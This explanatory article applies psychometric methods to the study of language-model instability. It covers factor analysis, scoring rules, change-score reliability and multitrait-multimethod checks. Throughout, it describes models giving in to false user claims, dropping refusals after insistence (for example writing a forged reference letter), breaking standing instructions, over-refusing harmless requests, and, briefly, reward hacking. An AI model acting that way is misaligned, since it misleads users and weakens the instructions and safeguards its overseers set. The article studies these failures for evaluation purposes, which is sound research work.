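# Is model instability one construct or many? Testing the question with factor analysis

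## The question and the ideas needed to test it

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most people use them through chat assistants. An assistant's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so it can take account of a correction or a new fact, but a user can also sometimes change its answer just by persisting. Model instability means giving up a position under pressure, or over a long conversation, when nothing relevant has changed.

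"Model instability" covers several failures that researchers have mostly studied separately, using different tests. A model may agree with a user who is wrong, drop a refusal, abandon an instruction from the start of the conversation, or let its own reasoning deteriorate. These failures could be symptoms of one weakness, or they could have little in common beyond the name. Psychologists faced the same problem with human abilities and developed factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many scores by a smaller number of unobserved variables. When these methods are applied to language models, the models take the place of the people and tests of behaviour take the place of the exams.

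### Four behaviours

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user against the evidence. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. The user replies that he is fairly sure it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees that it is Sydney.

Refusal erosion occurs when a model refuses a request and then complies with it later in the same conversation. For example, a user asks for a reference letter from a landlord who does not exist, and the model declines. The user says that everybody does it, then that the flat will be gone by tonight, and at the third request the model writes the letter. Tests that look similar can lack the initial refusal. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) ran scripted four-turn conversations with 60 models, including one in which the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day that never happened. In that conversation,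 94% of the models' lapses came in the first reply. Those lapses were not refusal erosion, because the models had not refused first.

Constraint override occurs when a model drops a standing instruction after later input encourages a response that breaks it. For example, a user asks for answers of under fifty words. Ten turns later, she asks for a comparison of three mortgages and gets four long paragraphs. This counts as constraint override only if the instruction is still in force. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, treat a constraint as binding until the user updates or revokes it, so the long answer would not be a failure if she had added that the model could take all the space it needed.

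Most of the evidence suggests that forgetting does not explain constraint override. Zhu and Yuan made two copies of each conversation at the point of the test, then gave the model its next task in one and asked it to restate the constraint in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule that it broke in the other copy. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, got a similar result with research proposals, where a scripted user kept asking for more novelty or another component. The models restated the original brief almost perfectly while their proposals moved away from it.

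Reasoning drift is a shift in premises or conclusions during reasoning, without new evidence. For example, a model planning a trip notes that the museum closes on Mondays, works through trains and hotels, and then schedules the museum for Monday. *Know When to Stop* (2026) formally defines one variety, answer drift. A reasoning trace that commits to successive answers â₁ to âₖ shows answer drift if âₖ is wrong and an earlier answer was right. This is narrower than reasoning drift, since a premise can shift without the model losing a right answer. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, describes another variety, in which the recorded state of a problem stays free of contradiction but the answer violates earlier commitments. After a solver had fed contradictions back to the models for repair, 98–100% of the remaining errors were of this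 kind.

The four overlap. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) documents cases in which pressure from a user changes the reasoning itself, for instance by changing what a model reports seeing in an image. These cases are both sycophancy and reasoning drift. In *SPINE* (2026), by contrast, most replies that gave in to pressure came with a reasoning trace that still held the correct position, at least in the four models whose traces could be inspected. The overlap matters for the test because counting one event towards two scores makes them correlate by construction.

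### What does not count as instability

Language models vary from run to run even without pressure. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each of its reasoning tests 30 times and found that the highest-scoring method beat the next-best method in only 77% of head-to-head runs. The variation persisted at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. So a model that changes its answer after a user objects might have changed it without the objection.

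*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's error into bias and variance. When the model answers the same question many times, bias is the part of the error that repeats and variance is the part that scatters. Squared bias plus variance gives the total error. Instability is closer to bias because both are systematic, but the paper measures bias from the right answer, whereas instability is a departure from what the same model does when nobody is pressuring it.

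Measuring it therefore takes a comparison condition. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it, and then had the user either oppose the verdict or make an empty remark about having looked at the question again. Their measure of yielding is a difference:

yielding = (rate of changed verdicts under opposition) − (rate of changed verdicts after the empty remark)

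The amount subtracted can be large. At one early stage in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the empty remark. Huang and Cai planted both verdicts equally often, so the verdict of a model that ignored the planted one would differ from it 50% of the time. At that stage the model was hardly holding to the planted verdict at all, and a raw count of changed verdicts would have made it seem to give in easily to pressure. In Kruthof's comparison condition, the user only types "Continue", which separates the effect of pressure from the effect of more turns. For studying decline over a long conversation, the proper comparison is a short one.

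The direction of a change also matters, because a model can move away from its own answer without moving towards the user's. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a test of 42 models that handle images as well as text, about 36% of initially correct answers changed before the dialogue offered any false answer. These changes may well be instability, but they are not agreement with a false claim, because the user had not yet made one.

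Justified updating is harder to set aside, since a model that never changed its answers would be useless. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. An answer can be well supported and still wrong, or unsupported and right by luck. They also show why testing for sycophancy alone is not enough. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much steadier. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's apparent steadiness is therefore a tendency to keep its answer even when it has good reason to change it.

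One way to separate the two is to keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party, then with the same opinion attributed to the user. It measures sycophancy as the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. This assumes that the user's opinion deserves no more credence than the third party's, which is reasonable for a trivia question but doubtful when the user is describing her own symptoms.

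A harder case is a model that cannot work out the right answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that on difficult logic puzzles models gave in to a wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, and in 3.5% when they could. Both cases satisfy the definition of instability, because nothing relevant changed in either. Still, giving up an answer the model could work out seems a different failure from following a confident user on a puzzle it cannot solve, and a tester has to decide before scoring whether to pool them.

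### From scores to a factor

Instability is a construct, an attribute that researchers infer from several measures because they can't observe it directly. Each measure is an observed score called an indicator, such as the share of conversations in which a model adopts the user's false claim. A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers posit to explain why indicators correlate. A loading is the strength of the relation between one indicator and the factor.

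The simplest model has a single factor. For each indicator,

x = λf + e

Here x is a language model's score on the indicator, and f is the model's level on the factor, which is the same for every indicator. The loading, λ (lambda), belongs to the indicator and is the same for every model. The remainder, e, is everything else that affects the score, including random noise and anything specific to that test. So a model with a high f should do badly on every test of instability, and worst, relative to other models, on the tests with high loadings.

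To see what this implies, put x and f on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that each e is unrelated to f and to every other e. Multiplying the equations for two indicators gives

x₁x₂ = λ₁λ₂f² + λ₁fe₂ + λ₂fe₁ + e₁e₂

Now average over language models. On this scale the average of x₁x₂ is the correlation between the two indicators. The average of f² is 1, and the last three terms average to zero because their parts are unrelated. What remains is

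r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Two indicators correlate at the product of their loadings. If sycophancy loads at 0.8, refusal erosion at 0.7, constraint override at 0.6 and reasoning drift at 0.5, then sycophancy and refusal erosion should correlate at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), and constraint override and reasoning drift at 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5).

The product rule makes the one-factor hypothesis testable. Four indicators have six correlations between them, and the one-factor model has to produce all six from four loadings. As a result, however the indicators are split into two pairs, multiplying the two within-pair correlations gives the same product. In the example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. With real scores the three products will differ somewhat, particularly when there are few models, but large, repeatable differences count against a single factor even if all six correlations are positive.

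Problems usually arise when the assumption about e fails. If the same AI judge grades two of the tests and is harsh on the same models in both, the two remainders correlate, and the judge's habits can look like a shared weakness. Differences in scores that come from the way of measuring are called method variance. The algebra also doesn't show what f represents. It could be instability, or it could be general capability with the sign reversed. Even if these problems are ruled out, a factor only summarizes how models differ and doesn't show that a trait produces the behaviour.

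### The rival hypotheses

One score per behaviour is too few to tell the serious alternatives apart. Suppose instead that a tester has three scores for each of the four behaviours, twelve in all.

| Hypothesis | Two scores for the same behaviour | Two scores for different behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Correlate at the product of their loadings, with no extra for belonging together | Correlate at the product of their loadings |
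| Several correlated factors | Correlate strongly | Correlate unevenly: some behaviours are close, others nearly unrelated |
| A general factor plus specific ones | Correlate more strongly than the general factor alone implies | Correlate at the product of their loadings on the general factor |
| No common structure | May correlate | Correlate near zero, or with signs that follow no pattern |

If instability consists of several correlated factors, there need not be four of them. Sycophancy and refusal erosion both involve a user who wants something, so they might share a social pressure factor. Constraint override and reasoning drift might share a factor for keeping track of information. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar reduction in a different kind of data, models' descriptions of themselves. Its questionnaire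 started from twelve candidate tendencies, including sycophancy, and the responses sorted into five factors.

A general factor plus specific ones would mean that every indicator partly reflects a common weakness, and that indicators of the same behaviour also share variation that this weakness doesn't explain. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a structure close to this within sycophancy alone. People's ratings of model replies grouped into three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), with a general sycophancy factor underlying all three.

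These two hypotheses are easy to confuse because both predict clusters of high correlations against a lower positive background. They differ on whether the background obeys the product rule. Four scores in two pairs cannot distinguish them, because the general-plus-specific model needs at least four general loadings and an extra link for each pair. With at least six unknowns for six correlations, it will fit almost anything.

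Earlier findings give some support to both answers. Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If a single mechanism governs how much later text outweighs earlier text, it could plausibly affect all four behaviours. But yielding also depends heavily on what specific training has covered. Yang and colleagues found that models endorsed a user's personal choice in 77.0% of conversations, but took the user's side on a contested policy, where training for neutrality applies, in only 13.1%. Developers may train refusals heavily and adherence to standing instructions hardly at all, in proportions that differ between companies, which would weaken the correlations between the behaviours.

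### Why the answer matters

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a developer could run the cheapest of the four tests and learn something about how a model would do on the other three, and a remedy for one failure might help with all of them. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) report a general factor across a much wider range of alignment behaviours and suggest both possibilities for alignment in general.

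Even then, the loadings limit how much a single test can predict. The loadings in the example above imply a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and reasoning drift, so either score predicts only 16% of the variance in the other. A shared remedy may also have shared side effects. Shapira and colleagues used prompts and other adjustments to reduce deference to users, but these also reduced the uptake of reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones.

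If there are several factors, a single "stability score" misleads. Suppose one model gives in to mistaken users in 40% of conversations but never drops a standing instruction, while another never gives in but drops standing instructions in 40% of conversations. Both have an average failure rate of 20% across the two tests. The first would be a poor tutor but a good drafting tool, and a buyer couldn't tell this from the average.

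### Three questions that are easily confused

"Do these failures go together?" can mean three things, and the answers need not agree.

The question can be whether the models that fail in one way are also the ones that fail in another. A factor analysis across models tests this, with each model as a data point. This is the sense in which instability might be one construct.

The same question applies to prompts. Within one model, do the topics or phrasings that bring out sycophancy also bring out constraint override? Prompts can matter more than models do. When Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of when language models yield, removing the type of task lowered McFadden's R² (a measure of fit that runs from 0 towards 1) by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the model family and 0.009 for the user's tactic. Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base yield on different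 items after different later training, so two models with the same average rate of yielding can differ in which items they yield on.

The question can also be whether, within a single conversation, a model that has conceded a fact is more likely to drop a refusal a few turns later. Here the data points are turns, and time is a confounder, because any two failures that become more likely as a conversation goes on will correlate across its turns even if they are otherwise unrelated. Not all measures of decline worsen together, though. In Kruthof's experiments, adherence to the brief stopped falling after the second turn, on average, while the proposals kept getting more complicated.

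Two failures can be correlated across models without occurring together within any one model. Suppose model A is sycophantic in 10% of its conversations and drops an instruction in 10%, while model B does each in 40%. The failures are perfectly correlated across these two models, yet within each model they might never occur in the same conversation. The reverse is also possible. If long conversations make both failures more likely by the same amount in every model, the failures will tend to occur in the same conversations, but that pattern won't help identify which models are worse.

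No study among the preprints posted since mid-2025 appears to measure all four behaviours on the same models and compare the rival hypotheses. Parikh's study comes nearest, with 60 models put under pressure over facts, improper requests and bad plans. However, it does not test constraint override or reasoning drift, and it relates yielding to each model's vendor and generation but does not test whether the different scenes share a factor. Results from separate studies cannot easily fill the gap. Kruthof tested seven models on standing constraints, as did Zhu and Yuan, but only four models appear in both studies, far too few to support a correlation.

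## Turning the four behaviours into scores

A factor analysis across models starts from a table with one row per language model and one column per indicator. Each cell holds one score, which a tester has to calculate from hundreds of conversations. How the tester calculates the scores can change which model ranks worst. It can also change whether the behaviours appear correlated, because a correlation depends only on the models' relative standing.

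### Baseline, pressure and scoring rule

A test of yielding needs a baseline turn, in which the model states its position before anyone objects, then one or more pressure turns, and a rule for deciding whether the model gave in. *SPINE* has all three. Its baseline turn is a question with a false assumption that the model should correct, for instance that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Claude Sonnet 5 then plays a user who is sure of the false claim and objects in one sentence per turn, choosing from a menu of 23 fallacies and plain disagreement. In a separate role, Sonnet 5 grades each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the false claim as a general truth). A run ends at the first 0, which counts as a collapse, or at turn 25.

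The table shows the share of 100 runs that had collapsed by each turn. A run in which the model never stated the correct position counts as a collapse at turn 1.

| Model | No correct position at baseline | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
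| Olmo3-7b-Instruct | 37% | 57% | 70% | 90% |

The length of the test strongly affects how far apart the models score. Gemini and DeepSeek are level at turn 5, 17 points apart at turn 10 and only 5 points apart at turn 25. By turn 25 almost every Gemini run has collapsed, so its score is near the ceiling and has almost no room to rise. An indicator on which all models score near the ceiling can't correlate with anything, even if the test is otherwise good. A pilot on a few models will show which length spreads the scores most, and here that would be around turn 10.

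A study of instability should count collapses only among runs in which the model had a correct position at baseline. By turn 5, Olmo had collapsed in 20 of 63 such runs (32%) and Gemini in 45 of 94 (48%). Olmo looks weaker than Gemini at turn 5 when all runs are counted, because in 37 of its runs it had no correct position to give up.

However, dropping the items that a model gets wrong at baseline means that each model is scored on a different set. *Talked Out of the Truth* applied this filter to five models, and only 127 of 462 items remained for all five. A tester can use only the shared items, which leaves a small and probably easy set, or fit a regression with a term for each item's difficulty, as that paper also did.

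Pressure is hard to standardise. When fixed scripts replaced the adaptive user in *SPINE*, DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The adaptive user is the stronger test, but it raises different objections with different models. A weaker reply followed 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals and 20.0% of those that used faulty logic, so a model that received more emotional appeals could look less stable for that reason alone. To compare models, a tester might keep the adaptive user but fix how often it uses each kind of appeal.

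Whether a half-concession counts as holding firm depends on the scoring rule. *SPINE* also has a set of "unethical queries", in which the user asks for advice that rests on a stereotype. In one reply, the model declined to say that the people of a certain country were thieves, but advised the user to act as if they were. Under the strict rule this counted as holding firm, although a separate flag recorded the discriminatory advice. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies. Such disagreements add noise if random and method variance if systematic.

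### Level, change or time to failure

There are three common ways to reduce the scored conversations to one number. A final level is the failure rate at the end of the pressure. A change score subtracts the failure rate in a comparison condition, as Huang and Cai's measure of yielding does. A time to failure is how long the pressure lasted before the model failed.

Time is awkward to average because some runs never fail. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed a solution from medical statistics, where some patients outlive the study. They put 700 questions to nine models, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and followed each one through up to eight challenges. A conversation with no wrong answer by the eighth challenge is censored, meaning that the tester knows only that any failure would have come later. The analysis estimates a hazard, h(t),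 which is the probability of failing at turn t for a conversation that has lasted until then. The probability of surviving past turn t is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A model with a constant hazard of 6.2% per turn will have failed in about 40% of conversations by turn 8. Another model might fail in 40% of conversations at the first challenge and have no further failures. Both reach the same final failure rate, although the first model's failures are spread over eight turns.

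Real models differ in this way. On the unethical queries in *SPINE*, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 20% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 21%. The reported averages imply that GPT's collapses came at turn 13 on average and Claude's at about turn 8. The published mean collapse turns, 22.6 and 21.5, are much closer together because they count every run without a collapse as turn 25.

The survival approach is a limited measure of instability because Li and colleagues count any wrong answer as the event, so a misreading or an invented fact counts as much as giving in to the user. They also found that an abrupt change in content between one user message and the next raised the hazard sharply, which is a good reason to give every model the same follow-ups. Their results on gradual change are harder to use because they seem to conflict. Accumulated change looks protective in the regressions, but the quarter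 of conversations with the most of it failed earliest. It may look protective only because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change.

### Separating sycophancy from updating

A model that moves towards a user's opinion may be treating it as evidence. Atwell and colleagues compare three conditions (no opinion, a third party's opinion, the user's opinion), which lets a tester split the movement into parts. They measure each part as a change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a change of one percentage point means much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

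For GPT-4o mini the total shift was 0.398, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 60%. A third party's opinion produced a shift of 0.323, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075. Counting the whole shift as sycophancy would overstate it about fivefold. It would also change the ranking, because Phi-4 14B has a smaller total shift (0.294) than GPT-4o mini but a larger user-specific shift (0.201).

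The split may remove too much from the sycophancy score. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning a single outside opinion can hint that the user shares it, in which case some of the third-party shift is also sycophancy.

Their other measure asks whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The model gives its probability for an outcome X before seeing some evidence E, and the probability of E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule then fixes what it should believe after seeing E:

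P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × P(not-X)]

Suppose the model initially gives X a probability of 0.30 and rates the evidence 80% likely if X is true and 20% likely if not. Its updated probability should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If it gives 0.63 without an opinion in the prompt and 0.80 when the user states one, the opinion has added an error of 0.17. But if it gives 0.45 without an opinion, which is too cautious, and 0.63 with one, deferring to the user has removed the error.

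The error measure is a poor indicator of sycophancy because deference can either raise or lower the error. In GPT-4o mini, deference increased the error by 0.097 where the model had overshot and reduced it by 0.104 where it had undershot, so the overall change was close to zero. The user-specific shift is the better measure for a factor analysis, and the error measure can show whether deference made the answers less accurate.

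### Scoring constraint override

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether a model keeps following an instruction when the conversation seems to show it doing something else. The user gives a simple instruction, such as translating every question into Russian. The experimenters then insert between 1 and 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that translate into French instead. The score is the share of trials in which the model's next reply follows the instruction. Each model's score on one instruction comes from 420 trials, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

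The 13 models ranged from 1% to 99% when the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, but five of them averaged below 10%. This floor effect hid real differences, because the same five models ranged from 4% to 42% on instructions that called for full responses. GPT-5.2 fell to 50% or below after one planted reply in the fixed-phrase version, but only after 43 in the full-response version. The full-response version is the more useful indicator because most instructions that people give an assistant call for varied responses.

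A tester who borrows this design should add trials with no planted replies. The shortest conversations already contain one planted reply, so a model that can't follow the instruction at all gets the same score as one that drops it immediately. The tester should also pair each instruction with its opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases 87% of the time when they were true or in line with its training ("I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when they were the reverse, so a test made up mostly of one kind would measure the model's preferences as much as its steadiness.

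The settings also have to stay the same. Hermes-4 70B followed fixed-phrase instructions in 2% of trials without step-by-step reasoning and in 68% with it. Each row in the table therefore represents a model in one configuration. Asking the models how they would behave can't replace testing them. On average, they predicted that they would follow the instruction in 14.3% of trials, but they followed it in 26.8%.

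### Scoring refusal erosion

A test of refusal erosion has the same outline. The baseline turn is a request that the model should decline, and the pressure turns repeat it as insistently as a disappointed user ordinarily would. The model fails if it later supplies what it first refused. Only requests that the model refused at baseline should count, which would exclude most of the lapses in Parikh's sick-note conversation. The rule also has to cover replies that still sound like a refusal but contain most of what the user wanted.

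On its own, this score rewards a model for refusing everything. *SPINE* contains an extreme case of this. Olmo3-7b-Base, a model without assistant training, often got stuck repeating one reply. Where that reply contained the correct position, the judge scored it as holding firm, although the model was failing to engage more than it was resisting the user. As a result, its collapse rate on the unethical queries was 8%, lower than that of any commercial model.

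The remedy is to pair the score with an over-refusal score: the share of harmless requests that the model still refuses after the same insistence. The harmless requests should resemble the others in topic and wording. Suppose that, by the end, model A complies with 10% of the improper requests and 50% of the harmless ones, while model B complies with 30% and 95%. A looks more stable on refusal erosion alone. One way to measure how well each model tells the two kinds of request apart is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

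d′ = z(share of harmless requests granted) − z(share of improper requests granted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The result is 1.28 for A and 2.17 for B. So although B gives in three times as often as A, it is much better at distinguishing what it should refuse from what it shouldn't.

The pairing matters for the factor analysis because stubbornness can look like stability in several tests at once. A model that rarely changes its answers will score well on both refusal erosion and sycophancy, and the two scores will correlate even if resistance to improper pressure plays no part. Shapira and colleagues documented Claude Opus 5's reluctance to accept suggestions from credible sources, which suggests this could happen. With the over-refusal score in its own column, a tester can check how much of the correlation over-refusal explains.

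### Scoring reasoning drift

*Talked Out of the Truth* compares a model's reasoning with and without pressure. Two language models separately judge whether the reasoning gave way and whether the answer did, and a third settles disagreements. On average, the rates at which reasoning and answers gave way differed by only 1.39 percentage points when the pressure came in the opening message, and by 0.77 when it came in a second turn. Entering one rate as reasoning drift and the other as sycophancy would put nearly the same score into the table twice. Measuring reasoning drift separately requires tasks in which no user pushes a false claim, such as writing long plans that must stay consistent with a fact established early on.

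The timing of the pressure also changed the ranking. When the pressure moved from the opening message to a second turn, Grok 4.2's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Only the second-turn version tests whether a model gives up a position it has already stated.

A cheaper approach needs no judge. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, read signs of trouble from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). At each step they add two quantities:

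I = D + H

D measures how far the probabilities have shifted since the previous step, and H is their entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. A reasoning trace's instability strength is the highest value of I in the trace. In models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters working on school mathematics problems, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher instability strength than a randomly chosen right one 66–74% of the time.

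This signal is useful for finding shaky traces, but it is not yet a score for reasoning drift. A peak can mark where a model catches its own mistake. In one set of 100 traces, 46% of those that peaked in the first quarter ended in a correct answer, compared with 14% of those that peaked in the second half. A model can also drift from its premises without any peak. And although the signal predicts which of a model's own answers will fail, its average may not be comparable between models, since some may spread their probabilities more widely than others.

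### Noise from runs, wording and order

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences between them. The rest is noise, some of which comes from random variation in the replies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions in the role of various people, and repeated identical calls. Pairs of answers to the same call differed 29.5% of the time.

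More noise comes from details that ought to be irrelevant, such as question order. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models personality questionnaires in 250 random question orders, with the temperature set to zero to minimise random variation. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters gave answers with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. If one order gives an error of 0.3, averaging over 25 random orders reduces it to 0.06. Using the same order for every model doesn't solve the problem, because an order that raises one model's score may lower another's.

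Tosato and colleagues also found that keeping earlier questions in the conversation made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent. They used questionnaires rather than tests of yielding, but pressure tests are also given in some order. Running all of them in one long conversation would therefore make the small models' scores noisier than the large models'. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this.

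How the model is asked can matter more than any of this. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five probability estimates per question instead of taking one at temperature zero, the user-specific shift of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.163 to 0.350, while that of GPT-4o mini barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.079.

The number of conversations per model also limits how reliable the scores are. A failure rate of 40% measured on 100 conversations has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is about 0.81, and 400 conversations per model would raise it to about 0.94.

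A tester can estimate reliability from the data by splitting the items in half and correlating the models' scores on one half with their scores on the other. *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension* did this with human readers, using 5,000 random splits of its trials. Each half is shorter than the full test, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts the correlation between halves, r, into the reliability of the full test. For example, a correlation of 0.67 implies a reliability of 0.80.

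### Why change scores are weak indicators

Subtracting a baseline is the obvious way to isolate the effect of pressure, but it can discard most of what made the two scores reliable. Put the baseline and the pressured score on a scale with variance 1, and give each a reliability of 0.90, so that 0.10 of its variance is error. If the two scores correlate at 0.80 across models, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40. The subtraction cancels much of what the scores share. The errors are unrelated, so they don't cancel, and their variances add up to 0.20. Half of the variance in the difference is therefore noise, and its reliability is 0.50. With equal variances, the general rule is

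reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two scores. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives an equivalent formula and notes that stable measures of the same construct, taken close together, tend to produce exactly the high correlation that causes trouble. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology experiments, where researchers subtract a baseline precisely because they expect it to correlate with the other condition.

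Noise in two scores weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true changes in sycophancy and refusal erosion correlate at 0.60 and both change scores have a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will be 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The table assumes that the original scores all have a reliability of 0.90 and shows how quickly the observed correlation falls.

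| Correlation between baseline and pressured score | Reliability of the change score | Observed correlation between two changes that truly correlate at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. A tester who found several such correlations might conclude that the behaviours are separate constructs, when the scores are too noisy to show what the behaviours have in common.

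Mixing kinds of score can also produce a false grouping. Suppose every pair of the four behaviours has a true correlation of 0.60, and a tester scores two behaviours as levels with a reliability of 0.90 and two as changes with a reliability of 0.50. The two levels will correlate at 0.54 and the two changes at 0.30, which makes the levels look like a closer pair. The product rule still holds, but it is hard to check with few models.

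Change scores can also make correlations too high. If a tester subtracts the same baseline from two pressured scores, any error in that baseline enters both differences. With the figures used above, this alone adds 0.25 to the correlation between the differences (0.10 / 0.40). Using separate baseline conversations for each indicator prevents this.

Floors and ceilings also distort measured change, because a score that starts near the end of its scale can't move much further in that direction. *Stable Personas* (2026) had observers rate how strongly models expressed an assigned persona during a conversation. Ratings of strong personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. Ratings of weak personas barely moved, but they began near zero and had little room to fall, so this doesn't show that the weak personas were more stable.

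Change scores can still be useful. If the baseline hardly varies between models, subtracting it does little harm. All four commercial models in *SPINE* stated the correct position at baseline on every unethical query, so their change scores would be the same as their final levels. Pressure may also make scores vary more between models. If the baseline in the worked example had half the standard deviation of the pressured score, the reliability of the difference would be 0.72 instead of 0.50. Low reliability also doesn't always mean that a test is bad. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that when everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect measure gives a difference score with zero reliability, because there are no differences in change to detect.

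The subtraction is still needed to establish whether a model yields to pressure at all. When correlating behaviours across models, it is usually safer to keep the pressured rate and the comparison rate as separate columns and report the reliability of each. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities corrects for attenuation, and turns 0.30 back into 0.60. The correction also widens the confidence interval, which with 30 models runs from about −0.14 to 1.19, above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

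## Checking that each behaviour is itself one thing

A correlation between sycophancy and refusal erosion is hard to interpret if "sycophancy" covers two unrelated habits, because the result will depend on which habit the tester measured. Tests that share a label sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's data, for example, two tests of reward hacking (earning credit by exploiting a flaw in the grading) don't correlate. So before running a factor analysis on the four behaviours, a tester has to check that different measures of the same behaviour correlate with each other, and that they do so more strongly than measures of different behaviours.

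### Two behaviours, two methods

Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one construct convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs don't correlate so highly that they seem to measure the same thing. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both together by measuring several constructs, each with several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

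Suppose a tester measures both sycophancy and refusal erosion in two ways. In one set of conversations, an AI judge grades the replies. In another set, a program searches the last reply for fixed text, such as the user's wrong answer or the signature line of a forged landlord's reference. The figures below are invented, with each score's reliability in brackets.

| | Sycophancy, judge | Refusal erosion, judge | Sycophancy, program | Refusal erosion, program |
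|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, judge | (0.85) | | | |
| Refusal erosion, judge | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| Sycophancy, program | 0.49 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Refusal erosion, program | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.29 | (0.80) |

The two values of 0.49 each link measures of the same behaviour taken by different methods. They show convergent validity because they are well above zero and also above the two values of 0.20, which link scores that share neither behaviour nor method.

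The judge's scores for two different behaviours correlate at 0.45, almost as strongly as two measures of the same behaviour (0.49). When each behaviour is measured by a different method, the correlation drops to 0.20, so more than half of the 0.45 is method variance. A tester who had only the judge's scores would greatly overstate how closely the behaviours are related. The 0.20 is too low, however, because neither method measures either behaviour perfectly. If the two methods have nothing in common, dividing it by 0.49 gives an estimate of about 0.41 for the correlation between the behaviours themselves.

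Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to show the same pattern of correlations under every method. Checking this takes at least three constructs, because two give only one correlation per method. Measuring all four behaviours by two methods would give eight scores and 28 correlations. The best evidence about a common factor would come from the 12 correlations between scores that share neither behaviour nor method.

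### How one judge can produce a factor

A judge can distort the correlations if it is harsher on some models than others, for instance because it gives chatty answers lower scores and some models are chattier. If it is equally harsh on every model, the correlations don't change.

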